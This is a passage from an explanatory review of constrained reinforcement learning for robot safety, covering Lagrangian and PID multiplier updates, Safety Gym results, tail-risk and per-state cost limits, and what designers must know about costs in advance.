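| 4 | 35 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0 | 0.24 |
| 5 | 25 | 0.14 | 0 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 6 | 15 | 0.13 | −0.10 | 0 | 0.03 |

The ordinary method would use the integral part as λ. This part peaks after the danger has passed, and at update 6 it is still near its highest value although cost is 10 below the limit. The PID version triples λ at the first sign of danger and lowers it once cost is low.

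For the delivery car whose probability p of driving fast changes gradually, the proportional term adds one piece to the earlier equation:

d²p/dt² = −1600η(p − 0.375) − 1600K_P dp/dt

The proportional term opposes motion in either direction, so it acts as friction on the spring, and p now settles at 0.375. Stooke and colleagues prove more generally that this term adds damping wherever cost responds to the policy, without changing the solution. The derivative term resists rises in cost before the limit is reached, and the integral term still removes steady violations.

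They tested this with PPO, mainly on Doggo. In DoggoButton1, proportional control removed the oscillations that the ordinary method showed at cost limits of 50, 100, 150 and 200, and kept good returns. In DoggoGoal2, with a limit of 50, it reduced most of the oscillations to the level of background noise at any learning rate K_I above 0.0001, while returns stayed fairly high up to about 0.1. Proportional control therefore worked across a thousandfold range of learning rates, whereas reducing oscillations with the ordinary method had lowered returns. They repeated the sweep in DoggoButton1, PointGoal1 and CarButton1, with four runs per setting, and proportional control reduced total violations in all three for every K_I below 0.1. Where they added derivative control, it also prevented the first overshoot.

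These results show that a Lagrangian method can train Doggo to make progress on its tasks while staying within a cost limit, which neither of OpenAI's 2019 baselines managed. But the limits were two to eight times the 2019 limit of 25, and the policy network had a memory, so the controller may not account for all of the improvement. Stooke and colleagues also scored safety by the sum of excesses over the limit, a measure that Ray and colleagues had considered and rejected. They compared their method with the plain Lagrangian method, but not with CPO.

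### What other groups found with PID

Independent results are mixed. *Saute RL* (2022) reports no significant difference between PID-Lagrangian and TRPO-Lagrangian, despite considerable tuning. On its Car Goal task, the average cost during training was 13.7 for PID-Lagrangian and 16.7 for TRPO-Lagrangian, compared with 16.8 for CPO and 19.9 for the unmodified baseline. On Reacher, another of its tasks, none of the Lagrangian methods converged.

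Ji and colleagues found that the PID version spent less of its training far above the cost limit than PPO-Lagrangian did, as Stooke and colleagues would predict. But its final policies exceeded the limit in more than half of the 40 navigation environments, more often than PPO-Lagrangian's did. In CarGoal1, it ended with a slightly higher cost than unconstrained PPO and 3% of PPO's return. Ji and colleagues list one set of gains for the PID method (K_P = 0.1 and K_I = K_D = 0.01), so gains that suited one robot may have worked badly for another.

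### How much depends on λ and its learning rate

Spoor, Serra-Gómez and colleagues measured how sensitive results are to λ in *An Empirical Study of Lagrangian Methods in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2025). They trained PPO agents on Safety-Gymnasium tasks, holding λ fixed throughout each run, and plotted the final return and cost for each value. The experiments in the expanded version cover eight tasks, four of navigation and four with speed limits, and use 25 values of λ between 0.1 and 10, with ten seeds per value and 35 million steps per run. The λ at which cost met the limit differed from task to task, and return fell at larger values. They found no general rule for guessing the λ that meets the limit, which is what Ray and colleagues had argued about fixed penalties.

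They then compared the best fixed λ with the ordinary automatic update. The automatic update ended with about the same return and cost on Circle and Goal, and did better on Button and Push. That is a strong result for a simple rule, since finding the best fixed λ took 250 runs per task. Spoor and colleagues attribute the difference to the path that learning takes. The ant that never learned to run under a fixed penalty suggests how this could happen.

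In the expanded version, which has more tasks and a second limit for each, the best of the fixed, ordinary and PID methods changed between tasks, and even between two limits on the same task. On PointGoal1, one of the simplest constrained environments, none of the three met a limit of 25. Results also varied widely between seeds. On one speed task, a method with an average cost of 17 had a standard deviation of 28, so single runs can exceed a limit that the average meets comfortably. Spoor and colleagues ask whether practitioners should therefore train with a stricter limit than the one they need.

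The study provides little evidence about λ's learning rate, because Spoor and colleagues kept it at 0.035 throughout. Their evidence that PID moves the stability problem into the choice of gains is also thin, because they tried only one setting, with K_P and K_I at 0.0001 and no derivative term. At that K_P, a cost 20 over the limit raises λ by only 0.002. Stooke and colleagues had used K_P values of 0.25 and 1 in their sweep, which are thousands of times larger.

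The sweep by Stooke and colleagues remains the most informative experiment on the learning rate. The *Lagrangian Methods* documentation page for OmniSafe, a library of constrained RL algorithms, similarly warns that a large initial λ or learning rate can lead to low reward, and small ones to violations. SafePO starts λ at 0.001 and uses a learning rate of 0.035 with Adam, an optimizer that rescales each step by the typical size of recent ones. While the cost stays above the limit, λ therefore rises by roughly 0.035 per update, whether the excess is 5 or 50, and takes nearly 30 updates to reach 1. Under the plain rule, λ would rise in proportion to the excess. Papers rarely mention such details when describing "PPO-Lagrangian", but these details can determine whether the algorithm meets the limit.

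### New methods and old baselines

Researchers continue to publish improvements on the Lagrangian update. In *Enhance the Safety in Reinforcement Learning by ADRC Lagrangian Methods*, Zhang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) replace PID with active disturbance rejection control, which estimates and cancels whatever is pushing a system off target. The ordinary and PID Lagrangian methods are special cases of their framework. They attribute those methods' violations to sensitivity to parameters and to the lag between cost and λ. They report reductions of up to 74% in the number of violations, 89% in their size and 67% in average cost.

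"Up to" marks the best case, and the size of such gains depends on how well the older methods were running. Ji and colleagues' comparison of codebases gives a sense of scale. On PointGoal1, swapping SafePO's PPO-Lagrangian for OpenAI's cuts the final cost from 1.50 to 0.77 times the limit, a reduction of 49% with no new idea involved, and the return goes up. A paper that took SafePO's figure as its baseline could report a large improvement that OpenAI's 2019 code already delivers. (Two of the ADRC paper's authors, Jiaming Ji and Yaodong Yang, also worked on SafePO.)

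The same doubt applies to claims to have beaten CPO, whose cost on that task ranges from 1.10 to 2.05 times the limit across three implementations. A fair comparison would tune the baseline as much as the new method. Zhao and colleagues tried to do this by tuning each algorithm's own parameters and holding the shared ones fixed. A fair comparison would also use more than one limit. Spoor and colleagues recommend at least two per task, one where permitting slightly more cost raises return a lot and one where it raises return only a little, such as 15 and 40 for PointGoal1. Most of the evidence since 2019 comes from a single limit, 25, which Ray and colleagues chose for their own experiments.

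## Does meeting the cost limit mean the agent is safe?

A robot that just meets the 2019 limit of 25 is still unsafe in one step out of 40 on average. The average doesn't show how the unsafe steps are spread over episodes or how serious they are.

### What an average of 25 permits

Suppose one robot has 25 unsafe steps in every episode. Another has none in nine episodes out of ten and 250 in the tenth. Both have an average cost of 25, so both exactly meet a limit of 25. If the second robot earns slightly more reward, it is the better solution to the constrained problem.

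The limit caps how common very bad episodes can be, but this is a weak guarantee against anything we would call an accident. Costs are never negative, so if more than 10% of episodes had a cost of 250 or more, those episodes alone would push the average past 25. By the same reasoning, at most one episode in 40 can be unsafe at every step.

Kim and Oh (2022), in *TRC*, describe two policies whose costs follow bell curves with the same average but different widths. If one policy meets a limit on average cost, so does the other. Suppose the average is 25 and something breaks when an episode's cost passes 50. This happens about once in 3.5 million episodes if the standard deviation is 5, and about once in 44 if it is 12.5.

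Trained agents' costs can also vary widely from episode to episode. In *Revisiting Safe Exploration in Safe Reinforcement learning*, Eckel, Zhang and Bödecker (2024) ran each trained policy for ten episodes, with three seeds, and reported the average cost of the worst half of episodes next to the overall average. For CPO on PointGoal1, the overall average was 42.6 and the worst half averaged 85.2. The second number is twice the first, so the better half of the episodes had no unsafe steps. On a task where a one-legged hopper has to keep to a speed limit, CPO's two figures were 18.7 and 19.2, so nearly every episode had the same cost. The random hazard layouts probably explain much of the difference, since only some layouts leave the robot a clear path.

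### One signal for every kind of harm

Ray and colleagues combined all unsafe events into one 0/1 cost, so the robot gets the same cost for brushing a vase in the Goal task as for hitting a moving gremlin in the Button task.

In the Button task, the agent can also trade one kind of event for another. Suppose the robot can reach a button by crossing a hazard circle, which takes ten steps, or by a route on which it bumps into a gremlin for two steps. The second route incurs eight fewer units of cost, but choosing it would be wrong if the gremlin stood for a person and the hazard for a wet patch of floor.

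A designer can give each kind of event its own limit, for example 25 hazard steps per episode but only one gremlin contact per hundred episodes. But rare events give the algorithm little to learn from. If each contact lasts one step, a robot exactly at the gremlin limit would have no contact in about three quarters of its 30-episode batches. A single contact in a batch would raise that batch's estimated cost to more than three times the limit.

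She could instead keep one limit and give serious events a larger cost, for instance by counting a gremlin contact as 100 hazard steps. But then she has to choose an exchange rate between kinds of harm, and the limit was meant to avoid a similar choice between reward and cost. Kim and Oh did something similar for a wheeled robot called Jackal. Hitting an obstacle ended the episode and added a cost equal to the number of steps remaining, so the added cost was very large for an early collision but almost zero for one just before the end.

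### Limits on the worst episodes

One way to rule out the robot with the occasional terrible episode is to limit the average cost of the worst episodes only. This quantity is the conditional value at risk (CVaR):

CVaR_α(C) = average of C over the worst share α of episodes ≤ d

C is the total cost of an episode. With α = 1/8, the CVaR is the average cost of the worst eighth of episodes. For the robot that always has 25 unsafe steps, it is 25. For the robot that has 250 unsafe steps in one episode out of ten, the worst eighth includes all of its bad episodes and a few good ones, so the CVaR is 200.

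Kim and Oh's algorithm, TRC, is a version of CPO that limits CVaR. To predict how an update will change it, TRC trains an extra network that estimates the expected square of the future cost, which together with the average gives the standard deviation σ. It then assumes that costs follow a bell curve. At α = 1/8, the formula becomes

CVaR ≈ μ + 1.65σ

where μ is the average cost. If no permitted step can satisfy the limit, TRC takes the step that lowers CVaR the most, as CPO does with average cost.

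The TRC experiments used Safety Gym's Goal task with all three robots and a cost limit of 0.025 per step, or 25 per 1,000 steps. The cost rose smoothly as the robot neared a hazard instead of jumping from 0 to 1, and Doggo had a separately trained controller for walking. CPO's average rate of hazard violations was at most 0.021 for every robot, which is below the limit, but in the same runs its CVaR, which measures the tail, was above it, at 0.041 to 0.058. TRC kept the CVaR below 0.02.

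They also trained policies for the Jackal in simulation and ran them on the physical robot. TRC hit no obstacles in ten episodes, while CPO hit an obstacle in four of its ten. Ten episodes is very few, though. A policy that hits something in a quarter of episodes would still have about a 6% chance of ten clean runs.

It is harder to tell from these results how much a tail limit reduces reward. Kim and Oh report that TRC performed 1.93 times as well as the next best method, but in the simulated tasks their score divides reward by one plus the number of violations. They say they didn't compare reward alone because it tends to fall as violations fall.

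CVaR is also harder to estimate. The bell-curve formula can be wrong when costs are very uneven. The robot with one bad episode in ten has a standard deviation of 75, so the formula gives a CVaR of about 149 instead of the true 200. Estimating the tail directly from data avoids the bell-curve assumption but uses only the worst eighth of episodes, which is about four in a batch of 30. In Kim and Oh's comparison, two sampling-based CVaR methods earned almost no reward, and their violations swung widely.

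### Limits on the probability of a bad episode

A designer may care less about the average bad episode than about how often an episode passes some level ℓ at which real damage starts. She can then require

P(C > ℓ) ≤ q

where q is the largest probability she will accept. This limit treats an episode just over ℓ the same as one far over it, so it controls how often things go badly wrong but not how badly.

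For small q, the probability is hard to estimate. If q is 2%, more than half of all 30-episode batches from a policy exactly at the limit would contain no bad episode. *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* avoids counting bad episodes by using Cantelli's inequality, which bounds the probability of a high value from the mean and standard deviation alone. The requirement becomes

μ + σ√((1 − q) / q) ≤ ℓ

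At q = 0.02, the square root is exactly 7, so ℓ has to be at least seven standard deviations above the average cost. For a bell curve, about two would be enough. The inequality requires a larger margin because it holds for every distribution with that mean and standard deviation, including very lopsided ones. If the average is 25 and ℓ is 100, the standard deviation can't be more than about 10.7.

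The paper's algorithm, Canary, adds this requirement to CPO's update. In one experiment, it was trained on a reimplementation of PointGoal1 with ℓ = 100 and q = 0.02. The table gives results from the second half of training, over 30 seeds. For this experiment, CPO limited the share of episodes with cost over 100 instead of the average cost it usually limits. CVaR-CPO and CPPO limit CVaR.

| Method | Episodes with cost over 100 | Seeds that met the 2% limit | Average return |
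|---|---|---|---|
| Canary | 1.1% | 87% | 4.0 |
| CVaR-CPO | 1.5% | 87% | 6.4 |
| CPPO | 4.5% | 47% | 7.3 |
| CPO | 6.0% | 0% | 12.1 |
| PPO | 51.2% | 0% | 69.0 |

Canary greatly reduced the risk on this task, but it kept only 6% of PPO's return and was no more reliable across seeds than CVaR-CPO. It had a clearer advantage on a task where a simulated ant has a limited battery, with all of its seeds meeting the limit and none of CVaR-CPO's doing so. Canary's return was again about 6% of PPO's.

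Canary didn't fully satisfy its own formula on either task. On PointGoal1, ℓ was typically about five standard deviations above the average instead of seven. Most seeds were still safe because the inequality requires more room than these cost distributions needed. This extra room serves as a safety margin for errors in training, much like the padded cost in the original CPO experiments.

The same results show that a normal distribution can badly underestimate how often rare events occur. At five standard deviations, it predicts a violation about once in several million episodes, but the actual rate was tens of thousands of times higher. TRC also assumes a normal distribution, though it measures only the worst eighth of episodes, where the error should be far smaller.

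Canary's estimates are steady only when costs are common. If most episodes have no cost, the standard deviation also depends on a handful of bad episodes, so it is no better than counting them. This is a drawback for a safety method, because a very safe agent will produce this kind of data.

### A limit in every state, and a limit of zero

The limits so far pool all episodes together, whatever situation the robot started in. Zhang, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *Augmented Lagrangian Multiplier Network for State-wise Safety in Reinforcement Learning*, impose a separate limit for every starting state x:

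F(x) = c_0 + γc_1 + γ²c_2 + … ≤ 0, for every x

F(x) is the discounted cost the agent incurs if it starts from x. The limit on F(x) could also be positive, which would reject a robot whose 250 unsafe steps always come from the same one layout in ten. But if the bad episodes came by chance from any layout, the expected cost would be 25 in each, and the robot would pass. With a 0/1 cost, F(x) can't be negative, so a limit of zero rules out any unsafe step from any start.

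A single multiplier λ puts the same weight on cost in every state, which Zhang and colleagues say makes the agent too cautious in safe places and not cautious enough in dangerous ones. They therefore train a neural network to output a multiplier λ(x) for each state x. The network makes the Lagrangian method's oscillations worse. When it learns a high penalty near a hazard, it tends to raise the penalty in nearby safe places too, and when the policy moves elsewhere, it can lose penalties that the agent still needs.

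Their remedy adds a term proportional to F(x)², which responds to a violation at once instead of waiting for λ(x) to grow. They also train the network towards a calculated target:

target λ(x) = max(0, λ(x) + ρF(x))

where ρ is the weight on the squared term. Zhang and colleagues report that the method beats existing algorithms on both safety and return. They also prove that it converges, but the proof assumes that return is concave and cost is convex in the policy, and that the networks can match any function exactly. Neural network policies don't generally meet these conditions.

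With a 0/1 cost, F(x) is never negative, so the target is never below the current λ(x). The penalty can only rise, as it did in the GUARD benchmark's experiments with a limit of zero. Setting a per-state limit makes the algorithm more complicated, with more ways to become unstable and no built-in way to reduce a penalty that has grown too large.

She can also require zero cost without any of these methods by setting the ordinary limit to d = 0. Costs are never negative, so their average can be zero only if practically every episode has zero cost, which removes the problem of uneven episodes. It also no longer matters that hitting a vase counts the same as hitting a gremlin, since neither is allowed.

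An agent that meets its cost limit may stop doing its task. On the physical Jackal robot, a CVaR method called WCSAC had no violations in ten episodes, even though its cost limit was above zero, but its total reward was −0.6. The robot earns reward for getting closer to its goal, so a negative total means it moved away from the goal more than toward it. Kim and Oh explain that violations early in training drove the Lagrange multiplier up quickly, which made the policy too cautious. In tasks with gremlins, even a parked robot may not have zero cost, because a gremlin can run into it.

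### Safety during training

All of these limits apply to a single policy, not to training as a whole. To measure safety throughout training, Ray and colleagues used the cost rate, although they acknowledged that this average can hide both swings in cost and harm done early in training.

Eckel and colleagues object that cost rate also ignores how unsafe steps follow one another. They regard one long stay in a forbidden area as worse than several brief visits to its edge, and think that the brief visits teach the agent more about where the boundary is. Their alternative is the expected maximum consecutive cost steps (EMCC). For each episode, they find the longest unbroken run of unsafe steps and divide it by the episode's length. They take the highest value in each batch of episodes and average over batches:

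EMCC = E[max over episodes in the batch of (longest unsafe run / episode length)]

A 1,000-step episode scores 0.025 if it has 25 unsafe steps in a row and 0.001 if those 25 steps are isolated. Eckel and colleagues calculated EMCC separately for each third of training and kept only the worst 10% of batches.

On the hardest version of a small custom navigation task, CPO and WCSAC had the same cost rate, 0.11, but WCSAC stayed in the forbidden area for longer stretches, which the cost rate doesn't measure. EMCC, which reflects the longest run of consecutive unsafe steps, was 0.20 for CPO and 0.50 for WCSAC in the last third of training. Episodes lasted 50 steps, so in its worst batches WCSAC spent about 25 steps in a row in the forbidden area, compared with CPO's 10.

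Dividing by episode length also helps when episodes can end early. On the hopper task, TRPO-Lagrangian had a lower cost per episode early in training than another method, partly because its episodes were much shorter, but its EMCC was higher, at 0.85 against 0.76.

But EMCC can also make a very unsafe agent look safe. A robot that is unsafe at every other step never has an unsafe run longer than one step, so it gets an excellent score despite being unsafe half the time. In the same experiments, TRPO-Lagrangian had the lowest EMCC late in training on three of the four navigation levels because it had learned to drive straight through the forbidden area by the shortest path. Its final cost on those levels was at least 9, against a limit of 5. Eckel and colleagues therefore recommend reading EMCC together with the cost curve.

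Some of their comparisons are also uneven. TRPO-Lagrangian and CPO collected 10 or 20 episodes per batch, while WCSAC and the other methods based on soft actor-critic (SAC) collected one. The highest of 20 values will usually be larger than a single value, even if the agents behave identically. On a Circle task, SAC with a Lagrange multiplier had about twice TRPO-Lagrangian's cost rate but a much lower EMCC, and batch size could account for part of that gap. It can't explain why CPO scored lower (better) than WCSAC, because CPO's larger batches would tend to raise its score.

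Whether consecutive unsafe steps are worse than scattered ones also depends on the harm. Overheating a motor for 25 steps in a row may destroy it when 25 separate steps would not. But 25 separate collisions with people are surely worse than one collision that lasts 25 steps.

### What a good score can show

In the closing chapter of his 2021 thesis, Achiam says Safety Gym is useful for checking whether a learning procedure is well designed and well implemented, but not for evaluating the safety of a system meant for the real world. Its hazards are crude versions of those in robotics, and they don't represent the range of hazards that AI systems in other fields would face.

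His reasons come from nuclear, chemical and aerospace engineering, where safety work starts long before anyone measures performance. Engineers first identify the losses they want to prevent and the hazards that could lead to them. They estimate the risk of each from how severe an incident would be and how often it would happen, then set requirements that keep the risk under control. They keep reviewing and checking the system throughout its life.

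Safety Gym covers only a small part of a safety assessment. Its 0/1 cost measures how often something unsafe happens but not how severe it is, and engineers define risk by both. The limit of 25 wasn't based on an analysis of the harm 25 unsafe steps would cause.

These fields also treat safety as a property of the whole system, because parts that each work correctly can still cause an accident together. A benchmark that tests one learning algorithm in a simulator can't reveal such an accident. A factory robot might stay within its cost limit and still hurt someone because a separate scheduling system sent a worker into its path.

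Achiam describes the case for explicit safety constraints as a partial attempt to connect AI safety research with established engineering practice, which he thinks most AI safety researchers don't know. He doesn't conclude that constraints are a mistake, but he wants the field to build standard hazard analyses, datasets and tests for particular uses of AI. For example, he says even the best constrained RL algorithm won't make a question-answering system give reliable medical advice unless someone has first assembled correct medical data and a way to score the answers.

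## What must the designer know about the costs in advance?

Achiam's comparison with other fields of engineering suggests that someone should identify the hazards before a system is trained. Constrained RL needs those hazards stated precisely. *A Survey of Constraint Formulations in Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Wachi, Shen and Sui, 2024) compares seven common ways to state a safety constraint, all of which require the designer to supply information before training.

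| What the constraint restricts | What the designer supplies |
|---|---|
| Expected total cost of an episode | Cost function, discount factor, limit |
| Expected time in unsafe states | Set of unsafe states, discount factor, limit |
| Probability of ever entering an unsafe state | Set of unsafe states, largest acceptable probability |
| Expected cost at each step | Cost function, a limit for every step |
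| Total cost of every episode, without exception | Cost function, discount factor, limit |
| Cost of every step, without exception | Cost function, limit |
| Cost of every step, with limits that change over time | Cost function, a limit for every step |

The last form suits a car on a road where the speed limit changes. Wachi and colleagues also mention constraints written in formal logic or in everyday language. These may make it easier for a designer to write down what she knows about the costs, but she still needs that knowledge in advance.

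Safety Gym's baselines use the form in the top row. A designer who applies it to a real robot assumes that she has listed every harm, that she can detect each one at the step where it happens, that her limit is meaningful and attainable, and that the robot can sense what it must avoid. Most of these assumptions are easy to satisfy in the simulator.

### A harm missing from the list

Safety Gym lets the user choose which kinds of object incur a cost, and some objects in the benchmark's own tasks incur none. The robot can hit the vase in PointGoal1 without a cost, and the same is true in the Car and Doggo versions of the task. It can also hit the pillar in Push at level 1 without a cost. According to Safety-Gymnasium's documentation, the robot in the updated version of that Push task has lidar for the pillar, but only the two hazards have a constraint.

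Hitting the vase in Goal1 adds no cost, so an agent can break it and still finish the episode with a cost of zero. Lowering the cost limit wouldn't protect the vase and could even put it at more risk. If the straight route to the goal crosses a hazard and the detour runs through the vase, an agent under a strict limit has a reason to take the detour, while an agent with no limit would go straight.

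Safety Gym's scores wouldn't reveal a harm that the designer left out of the cost function, because the final cost and the cost rate both come from that function, which the agent also trains on. In the grid worlds that Leike and colleagues published in 2017, as Ray and colleagues describe them, the agent received a visible reward, and a separate, hidden performance function measured whether it had done the job safely. If Goal1 had a hidden score that counted broken vases, it would test what an agent does about a harm its designer forgot.

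A designer who notices the omission can add the missing cost and continue training. Ray and colleagues recommend studying this situation, where the task stays the same but the safety requirements change, and suggest moving an agent from level 1 of a task to level 2. In Goal, that move adds a cost for vases. They didn't report such an experiment, so we don't know how many vases an agent would break before it adapted.

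Outside a simulator, the list has to come from studying the particular machine and its surroundings. Li, Ruan and Geng (2026), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Preference-based Constraint Inference*, consider it too expensive and impractical to write constraints that accurately reflect every safety requirement, even with dedicated engineering. Ray and colleagues cite research that tries to avoid needing the list by training agents to prefer solutions with few side effects of any kind. This could protect a vase that nobody had listed, but the designer would then need a good measure of side effects.

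### Detecting each harm when it happens

The simulator records every object's position, so it can check at each step whether the robot is inside a hazard circle or touching a vase. Even with exact positions, the designer must choose a threshold for deciding whether a vase has moved. Safety Gym ignores speeds below 0.0001 metres per second to keep noise out of the cost.

A warehouse robot needs instruments to detect unsafe steps, such as contact sensors or a camera with software that recognises people. Suppose the detector misses one unsafe step in five, at random. An agent with a recorded cost of 25 then has a true cost of about 31. The designer can correct for this by lowering the limit from 25 to 20, if she knows how often the detector fails. Errors with a pattern are worse. If the detector never registers people in dark clothing, hitting them adds nothing to the recorded cost, so the constraint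 doesn't protect them, just as it doesn't protect the vase in Goal1.

A cost function can also rank every episode correctly and still get the average cost wrong. Suppose four episodes have true costs of 10, 10, 10 and 90. Their average is 30, over a limit of 25. A function that gives the last episode a cost of 50 still ranks it as the worst, but the average is now 20 and the policy appears to meet the limit. Li and colleagues warn of this error in cost functions learned from human comparisons. They expect it to matter because a robot that has hit one obstacle is more likely to get into further trouble soon afterwards, which gives a few episodes extremely high costs.

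If a cost arrives ten steps late but within the same episode, the undiscounted total is unchanged, so the constraint still means the same thing. But the agent will find it harder to learn which action was responsible, since it has taken several others in the meantime. Some harms appear only after the episode ends, such as an injury reported the next day. These never enter the total unless the designer finds a way to trace them back to the right episode.

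### A limit that is meaningful and attainable

Safety Gym lets the user set the limit, and 25 has become the conventional value. How much contact that limit permits depends on the length of the simulation's time steps. If the robot made decisions twice as often, one second of contact would contain twice as many unsafe steps, so the same limit would allow half as much contact. A real deployment may not have episodes either. A delivery robot that runs all day has no natural point at which to reset the count, so its designer has to choose a period as well as a number. She might take both from accident records if the harm is familiar, but there may be no records for a new kind of machine.

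At least one policy must also be able to meet the limit. Suppose the safest possible policy has a cost of 30, because moving objects sometimes run into the robot whatever it does. No policy can then meet a limit of 25, and a Lagrangian method will keep raising λ throughout training. The designer will see the cost stay too high, but she would see the same thing if the limit were attainable and the algorithm were failing to reach it. She could estimate the lowest attainable cost by training an agent to minimise cost and ignore reward, but that would take another training run and, on a physical robot, more unsafe steps.

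### What the agent can sense

Each kind of object in Safety Gym has its own ring of lidar, so the agent only has to learn which rings matter, without having to work out whether an object is a vase or a hazard.

A camera shows all the objects in one image, so a robot that relies on it has to tell them apart itself. If it can't distinguish a patch of oil from a shadow, it has to either avoid both or risk driving through both, however carefully the designer has defined the cost of driving through oil. A separate camera on the ceiling could measure the cost by recording every unsafe contact during training, but the robot could still avoid only the hazards its own sensors show.

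Safety Gym doesn't fully meet this assumption either. A single lidar reading gives a gremlin's distance and rough direction, but not which way it is moving. Ray and colleagues trained feedforward networks, which act on the current reading alone, so their agents couldn't infer the movement by comparing readings. The simulated lidar also doesn't trace rays as a real device does. According to Safety-Gymnasium's *Objects* page, the tasks become significantly more difficult with the alternative that does.

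### Learning about harm by causing it

The designer must have a cost function, or an instrument that measures the cost, before training starts. The agent doesn't need to know the function. It receives a number after each step, and its cost network learns from these numbers to predict which situations lead to unsafe steps. After training, the policy can run without a cost signal, unless the designer keeps adjusting λ while the agent is in use, as Calvo-Fullana and colleagues proposed.

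The drawback is that the agent learns about a harm by causing it. An agent that has never entered a hazard has received only costs of zero, so it has no experience that would lead it to steer away. In its release post, OpenAI described the goal as algorithms that are safe even while learning, like a self-driving car that learns to avoid accidents without having any. The baselines can't do this because they have to keep encountering unsafe events to learn about them. Ray and colleagues were therefore particularly interested in methods that have a model of the environment or a replay buffer, a store of past experience the agent can learn from again.

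Agents take many unsafe steps even when training goes well. An agent that stays exactly at the cost limit throughout training takes 250,000 unsafe steps in a run of ten million, and 2.5 million in one of Doggo's longer runs.

A designer can also use her knowledge to prevent harm during training, not just to record it. Ray and colleagues cite methods in which a person overrides unsafe actions or a learned layer corrects them before the robot carries them out. Wachi and colleagues mention shielding, which blocks actions that would break a formally stated rule. These methods still depend on a correct list of harms, and they also need a more capable detector, because it has to recognise danger before contact.

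### Starting from something safe

Several theoretical papers study whether an agent can learn unknown costs without exceeding its limits in the process. Their guarantees rely on some other knowledge instead of knowledge of the costs.

In *Constrained Upper Confidence Reinforcement Learning* (2020), the agent starts with a model of how the environment responds to its actions, but not of the rewards or costs. In the paper's example, engineers can model how a Mars rover drives but don't know in advance which places are hazardous or worth exploring. With this model, the algorithm meets its constraints throughout learning with high probability. Without a model, according to the paper, an agent has to learn safety by trial and error and may violate the constraints early on.

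*A computationally lightweight safe learning algorithm* (2023) treats the environment's behaviour as unknown too. Without prior knowledge, nobody can be certain that a first experiment will be safe, so the paper assumes that the designer knows some safe settings for the controller. It also assumes a known Lipschitz constant L, which bounds how quickly safety can change as the settings change.

For example, suppose a known setting is safe with a margin of 0.2, and the designer assumes L is 2. Moving a distance x from this setting can then reduce the margin by at most 2x, so every setting within 0.1 is also safe. The agent can try one of these, measure its margin and extend the safe region from there. But if the true constant is 4, the guarantee fails, because the margin could run out at a distance of 0.05 and an experiment at 0.1 could do harm.

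The safe starting point doesn't have to be useful. For a robot arm that must reach a target without hitting an obstacle, the paper suggests settings that barely move the arm. *Safe reinforcement learning in uncertain contexts* (2024) makes a similar suggestion for a mobile robot that may be on any of several surfaces. The starting policy must be safe on all of them, because the robot can't tell which one it is on during its first experiment. Such a policy earns close to the minimum reward. Staying almost still is often safe for a robot arm, but not for a car on a motorway or an aircraft in flight.

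A known safe policy also proves that the limit is attainable. *Safe Multi-Objective Reinforcement Learning* (2026) assumes that the designer has a policy strictly within every limit, even if she doesn't know its exact costs. The agent runs this policy repeatedly to estimate its costs, then learns better policies. With high probability, every policy it runs is safe. The paper's bounds contain a factor that grows with the inverse square of the margin between the known policy's cost and the limit, so they are much weaker if that policy is barely safe. With a limit of 25, the factor is 25 times larger for a known policy with a cost of 24 than for one with a cost of 20.

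Earlier work on constraints that apply at every step assumed that costs are linear and that the agent knows either a set of safe actions in every state or a network of safe transitions between states. *Safe Reinforcement Learning with Instantaneous Constraints* (2023) drops the requirement to know safe actions or transitions and allows a broader class of cost functions, but the agent then commits some violations. For linear costs, the bound on total violation grows roughly with the square root of the number of episodes. With 100 times as many episodes, the bound is about ten times as large in total and a tenth as large per episode, though most of the harm may come early.

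The agent can start without knowing the costs, and even stay within its limits while it learns them, if the designer can give it a safe starting point and knows enough about how the environment or the costs behave. These conditions are hard to meet in Safety Gym. The cost of a single step jumps from 0 to 1 at the edge of a hazard, so it gives the robot no warning as it approaches, although the average cost over many random layouts may change more smoothly with the policy.

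In these five papers, "unknown" costs are ones the agent can observe or measure once it acts. The papers don't help a designer who can't measure the harm or never thought of it. *Concurrent Learning of Policy and Unknown Safety Constraints in Reinforcement Learning* (2024) goes further with a method that learns the constraints together with the policy. It reports about as many safe trajectories as a method given the constraints from the start, but notes that its own method requires considerable time from human experts.

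### Do constraints only move the alignment problem?

Ray and colleagues discuss an objection from within AI safety research that constraints move the alignment problem around without solving it. The alignment problem is how to make an agent behave as its user intends, and in RL it often appears as a reward function that looks correct but leads to unsafe behaviour. Constrained RL still needs a reward function and usually needs cost functions as well, and a mistake in a cost function can also make the agent unsafe.

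Ray and colleagues say that methods for learning rewards from human data can learn costs as well, and they don't claim that designers will write correct cost functions by hand. They also conjecture that separating costs from rewards makes safety requirements easier to learn and to transfer between tasks, and makes agents meet them more reliably. For example, a cost for striking a person still applies when a robot switches from assembling widgets to assembling something else, though the reward for assembling widgets may then be useless. The researchers argue that dividing instructions into "do"s and "don't"s helps a learning algorithm by narrowing its search.

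The argument about transfer is persuasive for collisions with people, but it doesn't cover every cost. In Safety Gym's Button task, the wrong button is any button other than the current goal, so the cost can't be separated from the task. Even when a rule transfers, the detector may not, if a new workplace has different lighting or people wear different clothes. Ray and colleagues reported no experiments on these conjectures. They recommended testing whether an agent that moves to a new task with the same safety requirements still meets them, or forgets them as it learns.

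The critics are right that the designer must still decide what the cost function contains. If she leaves out a vase, a constraint protects it no better than a penalty in the reward would. But constraints do remove part of the problem, because she no longer has to find the penalty weight that turns her safety requirement into the right behaviour.

In a related online debate among AI safety researchers in 2019 and 2020, Evan Hubinger regarded constraints as part of the objective, written in a slightly different form. On this view, constrained RL is mainly a way of specifying what the agent should do. It helps with safe exploration only to the extent that it limits the exploring an agent does in one episode to do better in later ones. Hubinger had earlier described much safe exploration research as putting a damper on exploration.

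Rohin Shah disagreed with that description. He thought Safety Gym made two separate proposals. One was to state objectives as rewards plus constraints, because the right penalty is hard to choose. The other was to measure violations throughout training. He thought the algorithms try to improve exploration, not reduce it. An agent that has hit a wall and received a cost shouldn't hit the wall again just because it has forgotten. Shah also pointed out that an engineer outside the system can use her own knowledge to guide training.

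Alex Ray, the Safety Gym paper's first author, largely agreed with the comments but expected some of the boundaries in the debate to fade. People learn without dividing their lives into episodes, so he thought the distinction between exploring within and across episodes might become obsolete. He also expected accidents and acceptable behaviour to lie on a continuum. A robot arm crashing into a table is an accident, but motions that wear out its joints faster than necessary are also worth avoiding. He wanted agents to learn such things efficiently, and repeated a joke that current methods learn not to run into a wall by running into it millions of times. He thought that, for now, anything that lets an agent learn from less experience probably also makes exploration safer.

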